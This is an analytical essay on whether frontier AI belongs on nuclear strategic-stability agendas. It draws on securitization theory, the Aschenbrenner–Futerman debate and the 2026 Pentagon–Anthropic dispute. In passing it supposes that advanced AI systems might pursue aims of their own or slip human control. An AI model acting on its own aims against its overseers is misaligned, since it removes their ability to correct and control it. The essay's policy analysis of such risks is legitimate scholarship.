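# The securitization objection to putting frontier AI on strategic stability agendas

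## What are securitization and strategic stability, and what is proposed for AI?

The securitization objection concerns where governments should discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time rather than AI built for one military task. Some governments and analysts want rival powers to discuss these systems in the talks where they already manage nuclear and military danger. Critics hold that doing so would give militaries control of the technology, increase secrecy and speed up the race to build stronger systems. Supporters answer that states already treat frontier AI as a security matter, so keeping it out of these talks would leave the race unmanaged.

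Securitization theory, from the academic study of international relations, explains how an issue comes to count as a security matter. Strategic stability is a concept that nuclear diplomats and military planners use to judge whether rival powers have reason to attack each other.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver set out securitization theory in a 1995 essay, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in a 1998 book. They argue that a danger, whatever its size, becomes a security matter only when someone presents it as a threat to survival and others accept that presentation.

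*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitization theory to American debates and lists the theory's elements. The securitizing actor is the person or body, such as a minister, that claims there is an existential threat. The referent object is what the actor wants to protect, traditionally the nation-state. The existential threat is a danger to that object's survival. Exceptional measures are steps outside ordinary politics, such as secrecy and emergency powers. The audience is the people who accept or reject the case for those measures. Presenting an issue in this way is a securitizing move, which succeeds only if the audience agrees.

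Suppose that the same model of electrical transformer fails in two countries and each loses power for a week. In the first country, ministers blame poor maintenance, the energy regulator holds public hearings, and the government weighs the repairs against spending on schools and roads. In the second, the energy minister points out that a rival state made the transformers and tells parliament that the rival can cut off the country's power at will. Parliament believes her, and the government bans foreign suppliers by decree, classifies the inquiry and puts the intelligence service in charge of the grid. Both countries suffered the same harm from the same fault, but only in the second did an actor persuade an audience that the nation's survival was at stake. If parliament had not believed the minister, she would still have made a securitizing move, but the issue would not have been securitized.

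The theory does not settle whether she was right about the rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that successful securitization means that the portrayal persuaded people, whatever the true danger, and they warn that governments can use it to justify authoritarian measures. Proving that frontier AI is dangerous therefore does not answer the securitization objection, which concerns what happens after people accept the danger as a security matter. The danger could still be real even if somebody has securitized AI.

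The theory also allows for securitization through practice, when officials handle an issue as a threat without any dramatic speech. Putting AI on the agenda of a nuclear dialogue could securitize it this way, even if the communiqué is mild. But an agenda item is hardly an exceptional measure in itself, since diplomats discuss even nuclear weapons in routine meetings. Whether such a meeting securitizes AI depends on what governments then do differently.

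Securitization also depends heavily on the referent object, the thing said to need protection. In national securitization this is the nation, usually threatened by a rival state. In macrosecuritization it is chiefly humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both in 25 American texts and statements about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Technical and scientific organisations tended to emphasise the danger to humanity. Government texts were divided between a language of threats, with a named adversary and calls for urgency, and a language of risks that regulators can manage, which some scholars call riskification. The two levels can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells worry chiefly that competition between states undermines the coordination that a danger to humanity requires. Coding texts shows how speakers frame AI, but it cannot by itself establish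 that audiences accepted the frame.

### Strategic stability and the people who discuss it

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms. It depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. While both sides keep that ability, neither gains by attacking.

Strategic stability weakens when one state believes it could destroy most of its rival's nuclear forces in a single blow. That belief creates a first-strike incentive. The rival, afraid that it may lose its missiles if it waits, then has a reason to launch on early, ambiguous warning. This crisis incentive can push two governments into a war that neither wanted.

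The arms-race incentive follows from arithmetic. Suppose a state wants 20 missiles to survive an attack. If its rival can destroy half its force, it needs 40 missiles. If better sensors let the rival destroy nine in ten, it needs 200. In general, a state that wants R survivors against a rival able to destroy a share p of its force needs R/(1 − p) missiles, and that number climbs steeply as p approaches one. The build-up then gives the rival a reason to respond.

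AI affects this calculation through p and through the time leaders have to decide. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a joint paper by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, considers what happens if AI makes surveillance good enough to find hidden launchers. It describes China as the most exposed because China relies on mobile land-based missiles, while the other four recognised nuclear powers rely more on submarines. A mistaken belief could do the same harm as a real breakthrough, since a government that wrongly thinks its rival has found its missiles may use them earlier. The paper leaves open whether AI will supply the breakthrough and names quantum sensing as another candidate. It also describes a possible benefit. If software analyses warning data faster than a human analyst, the person who must judge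 the result gains time, though not if both sides use the saved time to react faster.

The scope of strategic stability is disputed. *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim, 2021) records a 2020 United States Institute of Peace meeting at which American and Chinese security experts covered missile defence, space, cyber operations and AI alongside nuclear forces. Under a definition this broad, AI is already part of strategic stability.

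Washington and Moscow have the longest record of bilateral talks, while Washington and Beijing have a much shorter one. American and Chinese officials held consultations on arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. The only standing forum for all five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) is the P5 process, which began with a conference in London in 2009.

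Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state, describes who attends the P5 process in *The Potential of the P5 Process*. Until December 2021 the principals were senior nuclear policy officials, at the rank of undersecretary or deputy minister. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the five governments sent officials two levels lower, and less often. Some participants told Countryman that these junior meetings were often more substantive. States without nuclear weapons have no seat, and some have complained of a "cartel". AI specialists apparently do not normally attend either, since the European Leadership Network's commentary *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (April 2026) urges the five to add technologists to their delegations. The process has no mandate to negotiate treaties, and the same commentary stresses that it works by consensus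 and exists for consultation.

### A narrow proposal and a broad one

People who want AI on these agendas often mean different things. The narrow proposal concerns AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, links and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. Its core is a promise that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

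Much of that promise already exists in pieces. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed it for the United States and China in November 2024, two months after the United States, Britain and France had backed human control at a conference in Seoul on military AI. Russia joined neither statement. The Future of Life Institute paper would turn these fragments into a joint declaration by the five, and add practical rules:

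- no cyberattacks on each other's command systems or crisis channels;
- a physical gap between the launch command and the software that supports decisions or gives early warning;
- a separate source of information wherever probabilistic AI helps to detect threats;
- a quick line of communication for use when an AI system malfunctions.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for a binding agreement, if possible, and automated "firebreaks" that would block any AI action leading towards nuclear escalation. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington membership group. He considers the principle of human control necessary but far from sufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other accountable.

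The broad proposal covers general-purpose frontier AI itself, including what the strongest systems can do, how quickly companies and states develop them, and what rivals should do when one of them behaves unexpectedly. Advocates tend to reach it by extending the nuclear case. In September 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times covered recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had endorsed the plans. They go well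 beyond the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since an autonomous system that attacks a power grid may have no connection with those weapons, but they still regulate conduct, not the development of AI.

Kimball goes further in his diagnosis. He cites a warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research, and he concludes that governments can no longer handle the dangers of AI and of nuclear war separately. But nearly all his remedies concern nuclear operations.

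The securitization objection applies mainly to the broad proposal. Armed forces already operate nuclear command systems, governments already classify most important details about them, and nobody expects a civilian regulator to take them over, so talks about AI in those systems remove little from ordinary politics. But private companies build frontier AI, the public uses it for everyday work, and civilian officials make many of the rules. Moving it into a security venue may change who makes decisions about it and how much outsiders can learn.

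The two proposals overlap, although one is for a promise about a particular use of AI and the other is for a promise about the technology itself. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises an online meeting of non-government experts from the five powers, where participants pointed out that the people who brief a leader could be using AI to compile their information. If those aides rely on a general-purpose model, a promise about human control of nuclear weapons already involves frontier AI.

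Nuclear specialists have their own reasons to prefer discussing particular uses of AI. Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, worries more about the effect on nuclear talks than on AI. States could refuse to address AI in command systems until they received concessions on missiles, which would deepen an existing deadlock. She adds that vague discussion of AI as a revolutionary force can encourage hype and feed an arms race, which is close to the securitization critics' own complaint. She would start with modest technical topics, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for treaty verification, in a dedicated group of experts. She counts AI in nuclear command among the "contentious and amorphous" subjects to avoid at first, so on her view even the narrow proposal to discuss it may be too broad for a formal nuclear forum.

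### What the five powers have done since 2022

On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the P5 states jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The next day Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that strategic stability "goes beyond nuclear" and that the P5 process should expand to cover outer space, missile defence and "even AI and other emerging technologies", as The Japan Times (2022) reported. The ministry's own account, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022), also includes cyberspace.

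Fu did not limit AI to nuclear command, so his wording could cover the broad proposal. But he could hardly have meant today's frontier systems, because he spoke almost eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His list also illustrates Rand's worry about linkage, because it tied AI to missile defence and space, on which the five already disagreed.

Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Countryman reports that lower-level meetings over the next three years covered only nuclear posture and risk reduction, and he lists AI in nuclear command among the subjects the five should add. Official statements in *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), a chapter of an NPT briefing book, fit that description. China took the chair after July 2024 and convened a meeting in Dubai that December. Its press release describes a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines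 and does not mention AI. Britain, in the chair from September 2025, reported exchanges on doctrines, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce it.

In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute paper stated that the official P5 process did not include the link between AI and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 the European Leadership Network commentary still found no structured engagement among the five states on how AI is changing relations between nuclear powers, and proposed a working group. The experts at the Geneva Centre's meeting had called the P5 process the "obvious place" for the subject, but noted that the five were wary of it for reasons including confidentiality, competition and a denial that any risk existed.

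Someone may still have raised AI behind closed doors, since the published accounts run to only a few sentences each. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source, the Arms Control Association reported that the five are holding closed consultations that include AI risk. It is safer to conclude only that AI has had no visible, regular place in the process.

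New START, the last agreement that put binding limits on American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, although the two countries still carry out a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures. The Trump administration responded by calling for strategic stability talks among all five powers. In May the NPT review conference ended without consensus, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Delegates had raised the destabilising effects of AI among many other concerns. Britain had gone into the conference hoping for a stronger strategic stability dialogue among the five, its ambassador told a parliamentary forum recorded by British Pugwash (2026).

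In November 2025 Beijing published a white paper on arms control that included its first chapter on governing outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang (2026) interprets this as a sign of a more active policy in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. Beijing is still unwilling to negotiate limits on its own nuclear forces, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are much larger.

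Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin held a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Beforehand, Khaama Press' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Cuts With Putin and Xi* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments had explored possible agreement on AI in nuclear command, which is the narrow proposal. In their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders commit themselves to strategic stability and to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they set no timetable and do not mention AI. Trump mentioned AI only separately, saying that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for it were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Washington and Beijing had by then already planned their own government-level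 talks on AI.

The Shenzhen text also leaves open who would take part. Its nuclear clause does not call for Britain or France to join. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* examines this gap and the case for including them. Both countries have been reluctant to accept nuclear talks outside the P5 process, while Russian officials have in the past insisted on their inclusion. States without nuclear weapons are also pressing the nuclear powers. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their arsenals and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

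## What does the objection claim?

The case for putting AI on strategic stability agendas assumes that talks between rivals can do little harm, even if they achieve little. The securitization objection denies this. Wæver wrote his warning about the word "security" in general, and the main critics of securitizing AI were writing about American essays and company lobbying, so their argument needs some reconstruction before it bears on talks between nuclear powers. It has five premises:

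1. Whether frontier AI counts as a security matter is partly a choice, which the danger alone does not settle.
2. Putting frontier AI on the agenda of a security venue helps to make that choice.
3. Once governments have made it, control shifts towards the armed forces, secrecy increases and states race faster.
4. These effects raise the danger that the talks exist to lower.
5. Other frames or venues would address the same danger and do less harm.

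If all five hold, governments should keep frontier AI off strategic stability agendas.

The claim that security status is partly a choice is mainly conceptual, because it follows from how securitization theory defines a security matter. No test of an AI system could refute it, though a reader may reject the definition. How much choice officials have is an empirical question, and they may have little once their rivals, legislatures and armed forces all treat AI as a threat.

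The claim about venues is partly conceptual, because the theory allows for securitization through practice, but how much a particular meeting contributes to securitization is an empirical question. If every government attending already treats AI as a matter of survival, adding it to the agenda may change nothing.

The objection makes three separate empirical claims, about military control, secrecy and racing, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a government could classify AI companies' work without giving its military any say in it. The objection can hold even if some of these claims are false, but it is weaker for each one that is.

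Some of these effects raise the danger more clearly than others. Anything that intensifies an arms race undermines strategic stability almost by definition. The effect of secrecy is less clear, because it can hide an accident from regulators but can also keep a dangerous model from thieves.

The objection depends on the empirical claim that better frames or venues exist. The other premises show only that security talks have a drawback, which governments might accept if the alternative forums excluded China or Russia, or had no influence on them.

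### Wæver's warning about the word "security"

The idea that calling something a security issue is a choice comes from Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the 1995 essay that introduced securitization theory. In the 1980s reformers wanted governments to treat the environment, welfare and migration as security issues alongside defence. Wæver thought they too easily assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He argued that the word is historically tied to states defending themselves against each other, so applying it to a new problem brings in the ideas of a threat, a defence and a leading role for the state. He called the label "a political choice" and warned that people in power can use it to gain control of an issue.

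Wæver notes that small states often decline to describe a powerful neighbour's pressure as a threat to their sovereignty when they can do nothing about it. His example is Finland's dealings with the Soviet Union.

He also denied that security is simply the opposite of insecurity. In his terms, secure and insecure governments both see a threat, but only the secure ones have an answer to it. He preferred a third condition, in which people deal with a problem through ordinary politics and do not see it as a threat. His slogan was "less security, more politics!" The slogan came out of Cold War Europe, where communist governments treated almost any contact with Western society as a danger. He thought détente helped to soften those governments by removing some of their excuses for repression.

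His closest parallel to AI is the campaign for "environmental security", about which he collected four warnings:

- People mostly cause environmental harm unintentionally, while security policy grew up around one state trying to impose its will on another.
- Centralised state action suits organised violence but few environmental problems, a point he took from Richard Moss, who feared that it might even militarise them.
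- Talk of national security encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", as Daniel Deudney argued, and so to overlook their own country's contribution.
- Security is a conservative idea, which protects existing arrangements whether or not they deserve it.

The point about "us" and "them" applies easily to AI. An American official who regards AI as a contest with China may pay less attention to what an American company is building. The point about intention applies less well. Carbon dioxide has no aims, but many people worry that an advanced AI system will pursue aims of its own, and states could also deliberately use such systems against each other.

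Wæver's account also allows for the opposing view. He describes security problems as developments that threaten a state's sovereignty in a particularly rapid or dramatic way, and a technology that could disarm a nuclear power within a few years would fit that description. At the end of the essay he concedes that securitization may sometimes seem necessary. He imagines someone who fears rivalry and war between European powers supporting it to impose limits on those powers. Supporters of AI talks could make much the same argument.

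### Aschenbrenner's case for a national lead

"Situational Awareness", an essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a rapid and dramatic threat of this kind. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, and then superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human. He forecasts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

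Aschenbrenner's argument about China, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, starts from military power. In 1991 an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 coalition troops and at least 20,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated researchers would compress decades of weapons development into a few years. The leading country might be able to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, which would end the rival's second-strike capability.

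He considers an early safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise how dangerous it could be to fall months behind, and so would have a strong reason to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated with a secret crash programme would have gained little. Limiting superintelligence would be more like abolishing nuclear weapons, because the first state to break the rules could overwhelm the others.

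Aschenbrenner also expects a lead to make the technology safer. He argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush ahead for fear of China, whereas a two-year lead would let it pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment to check that it could control its systems. Once its victory was clear, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the technology's peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on proliferation.

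So Aschenbrenner does want an agreement between the rivals, but only after one of them has effectively won. This makes him an awkward opponent for critics of strategic stability talks, because he uses the security frame to argue against a treaty now, whereas people who want AI on nuclear agendas use it to argue for early discussion. Yet he gives one of the best reasons for discussing it early. He expects that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because each side will want to disable the other's computing clusters before falling irreversibly behind.

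### Futerman's critique

Gideon Futerman published the fullest statement of the objection as it applies to AI, *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), on 15 July 2024 under the username Deogin. He holds that Aschenbrenner's essay is performative, a term from the philosophy of language for speech that carries out an act, as a promise does. Aschenbrenner presents the race and the government project as coming, and Futerman replies that the essay makes them more likely by persuading influential readers that national survival depends on them.

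Futerman illustrates the underlying theory with a thought experiment. Suppose one country builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Almost nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five, bombing the launch site would seem a plausible response. Futerman concludes that the number of deaths does not decide what counts as a security matter. That is right, but the example does not show that the label alone explains the different responses. Firing a missile shows an intention to attack and suggests that more missiles may follow, so the neighbour has a reason to respond differently even before anyone calls it a security matter.

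The essay can help create the world it describes only if American officials accept that the country's survival is at stake and give AI priority over other spending, and rival governments then respond in kind. Futerman thinks the American decision could bring superintelligence forward by years, especially if building it costs much more than Aschenbrenner assumes, since only a state that feared for its survival would pay for it.

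Werner (2024) explains this last step in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. American companies aim their warnings about China at Washington, but Beijing can read them too. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the losers will live in permanent subjection, it makes sense for them to catch up or to stop everyone else, perhaps by attacking Taiwan and its chip industry. Each Chinese move then seems to confirm the American warning. Werner suspects that some companies promote this story to avoid regulation or win public money, although she accepts that the heads of the leading laboratories may sincerely believe it. She also concedes that, in her view, other factors such as talent, openly published methods and hardware matter far more to China's chances of catching up than securitization does.

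The performative claim is hard to test. Aschenbrenner's forecast and Futerman's criticism both predict a race, so a race would not show which is right. Better evidence would be whether governments changed their plans after they adopted the language of survival or after they saw what new models could do.

By Futerman's count, Aschenbrenner's essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, but three of those uses refer to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity. Futerman concludes that Aschenbrenner's referent object is the United States and his enemy is China, whereas people who want to protect humanity would usually name superintelligence itself as the threat.

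These counts are weak evidence. In an essay of about 50,000 words, 31 mentions amount to roughly one every 1,600 words, and Futerman gives no comparable text to show whether that is a lot. Some of the mentions may not claim any threat, since Aschenbrenner uses the phrase "national security establishment", which names a set of institutions. A search for "humanity" also misses other words for the same concern. Aschenbrenner writes of "self-destruction" five times in the chapter on China alone. In the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he worries that "mankind" will use its new weapons for mutual annihilation, or that it will fail to control the systems it builds.

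Aschenbrenner's explicit claims are better evidence of his framing than his vocabulary is. The same chapter sets out three principles of what he calls AGI realism: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". The third principle, on safety, covers all of humanity, but the other two determine the policy. He dismisses calls for an indefinite pause in a single sentence, without weighing the case for a pause. Futerman is therefore right that the national frame dominates, though Aschenbrenner adopts it largely to protect everyone.

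Futerman has a better argument about whether anybody could use the lead that Aschenbrenner wants. To build the lead, the government must believe that national survival depends on winning, but to use it for safety, it must then slow down voluntarily while its rival is still working. Futerman doubts that officials could make this switch, because they would have to desecuritize AI just when it seemed most important. Aschenbrenner can answer that a comfortable margin reduces the fear that makes slowing down impossible. They disagree about how governments with a lead behave, and the essay's vocabulary has little bearing on that.

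Futerman wants governments to treat humanity as the referent object instead. A state trying to protect the nation tends to rely on deterrence and military strength, while a group of states trying to protect humanity has more reason to accept common limits. He relies on a doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who found that great powers tend to neglect dangers to humanity when the national frame prevails. Futerman thinks successful macrosecuritization would probably be safer in the long term than ordinary regulation.

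Futerman disagrees with Wæver here. Wæver wanted less security altogether, and in 1995 he dismissed "global security" as an unclear term because he thought the concept of security refers to the state. Wæver and Buzan later extended the theory to larger groups, and Futerman draws on that work. But the original warning about power still applies, because someone who speaks for humanity in an emergency can also claim special powers and demand secrecy. Futerman admits that his post does not settle whether a humanity frame would crowd out ordinary politics, though he expects it to do so much less than a national frame would.

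### The rivalry under another name

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. The United States and China already compete over territory, trade and weapons. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to notice AI as revenues and capabilities grow, and no choice of words would prevent that. A reader commenting on Futerman's post made a similar point, objecting that Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between stories and neglected the incentives behind them. The reader quoted Aschenbrenner's explanation of why a treaty would be unstable.

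Futerman conceded that he had missed the passage, but gave two answers. First, whether a treaty would collapse depends on what states want. If they mainly want to be safe, and do not seek dominance for its own sake, they may prefer mutual restraint to a race that neither can be sure of winning. Second, even if a treaty were unstable, that would not mean governments should adopt the national frame, because they could still use ordinary regulation.

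The reply about rivalry is strong against the claim that words alone produce arms races, but weaker against the more modest claim that words affect how intense a race becomes. How many missiles a state builds depends on how much of its force it thinks a rival could destroy, which it often has to estimate years ahead. If an essay convinces a government that AI will soon expose every hidden launcher, the government will raise its estimate before any such system exists and may start building more missiles immediately. It may be right to do so if the forecast is accurate. Anyone who raises the objection therefore has to address how powerful AI will become.

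### A strong objection and a moderate one

The scope of the objection depends on which security venues the objector means. The strong version would keep AI out of all of them, including nuclear risk talks, defence dialogues and the UN Security Council. This version is the closest to Wæver's slogan and is easy to apply, but it would also exclude the narrow proposal about nuclear command, which would remove little from civilian politics.

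None of the three critics goes that far. Wæver accepts that securitization may at times seem necessary, and Futerman wants governments to securitize AI on humanity's behalf. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage, and she wants states to address legitimate security concerns through cooperation.

Futerman even sketches a bargain that would suit a strategic stability agenda. He argues that if superintelligence threatened to break nuclear deterrence, each side would have a reason to strike before the other finished building it, so both would have an interest in not building it. Nobody has the technology yet, so neither would have to give up an existing advantage. Each could watch the other for signs of a secret project, and an implicit threat of force would back the agreement. He objects to framing the rival as the threat, and a nuclear dialogue need not adopt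 that frame.

Supporters of the moderate objection would keep general-purpose AI out of military-led venues and leave AI in nuclear command to the officials who already deal with it. They need less evidence than supporters of the strong version, because they have to show only that military leadership of the talks does harm. They can accept a forum in which foreign ministries or civilian AI regulators discuss the same dangers.

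But both its boundaries are difficult to maintain. A discussion of nuclear command could soon turn to frontier AI, because a leader's aides may use frontier models. "Military-led" is also a poor description of the P5 process, where the principals have been nuclear policy officials. A moderate objector who still wants frontier AI kept out of the P5 process has to explain what makes that process unsuitable. If the problem is the nuclear subject matter, the same governments could meet separately about AI. If the problem is secrecy, a separate meeting would help only if the participants published more than nuclear diplomats usually do.

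## Does a security frame give militaries control of AI?

The first of the objection's three empirical claims is that once governments treat frontier AI as a security matter, control of it shifts towards the armed forces. Control here means the power to decide what people may do with a system, how safe it must be, and which of its faults count as dangers. A defence ministry could gain that power in several ways without taking over a laboratory.

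| Route | What would show that control had moved | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | The ministry punishes a company's refusal outside its own contracts, or its terms become the norm for everyone | The ministry buys from a supplier that accepts its terms |
| Emergency powers | Officials compel a company to supply or change a model | A threat to do so |
| Military safety standards | Officials approve a system that would have failed the earlier standard | Companies use looser vocabulary |
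| Staffing of negotiations | Defence officials lead the delegation and can overrule civilian colleagues | An officer sits in the room |
| Definition of the risk | Civilian bodies can no longer reject the ministry's assessment | The ministry publishes its own view |

The best evidence comes from a 2026 dispute between the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models.

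### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the dispute. The judge was scathing about the government, but most of the facts she relied on were undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The department was content with these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

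That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

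Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-defence work.

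The department formalised the designation on 3 March. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that it had grown hostile in the press. But Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government later backed away from the first argument. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

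### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the measures in March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that they unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, denied it a fair process and went beyond what the law allowed.

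The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not require any bad motive on Anthropic's part, though the dissenting judge thought the law did.

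Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation and the related actions by other agencies, but the department can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under the second (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because of its terms of service, and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost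 on a partisan site.

### Would an ordinary contract dispute have gone the same way?

Part of the dispute would have happened without a security frame, because securitization isn't needed to explain why a military wanted fewer restrictions. Big customers often want more rights than a supplier will sell, and when talks fail they buy elsewhere. Lin pointed out in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported.

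The punishment is harder to explain that way, because Anthropic also lost civilian customers that had no interest in either of the two military uses of Claude it had refused to allow. The California court described how civilian agencies reacted to Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service the same day. The health, treasury and veterans' departments soon cut off access, as did the federal agency that regulates housing finance. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

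The two courts disagreed about the motive. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded they were responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to its advocacy. If Lin is right, officials used a security label against a critic, which is the abuse Wæver warned about. If the majority is right, the implications are wider, because a company can become a security risk by limiting how the government uses its product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a power traditionally associated with hostile suppliers may now reach American firms whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

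But the frame was not sufficient by itself. The department already regarded Claude as a national security tool in 2024 and 2025, when it accepted the same two prohibitions and praised the product. The contract rule, the publicity and the administration's anger were new. That anger was partly political, and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". An administration that wanted to hurt a critic might have found another way, but security law provided a quick one and gave judges a reason to hesitate. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

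This was also a domestic dispute, not one prompted by talks with China or Russia. It supports the claim that a national security frame can shift control, but it is little evidence of whether an agenda item in a nuclear dialogue would do the same.

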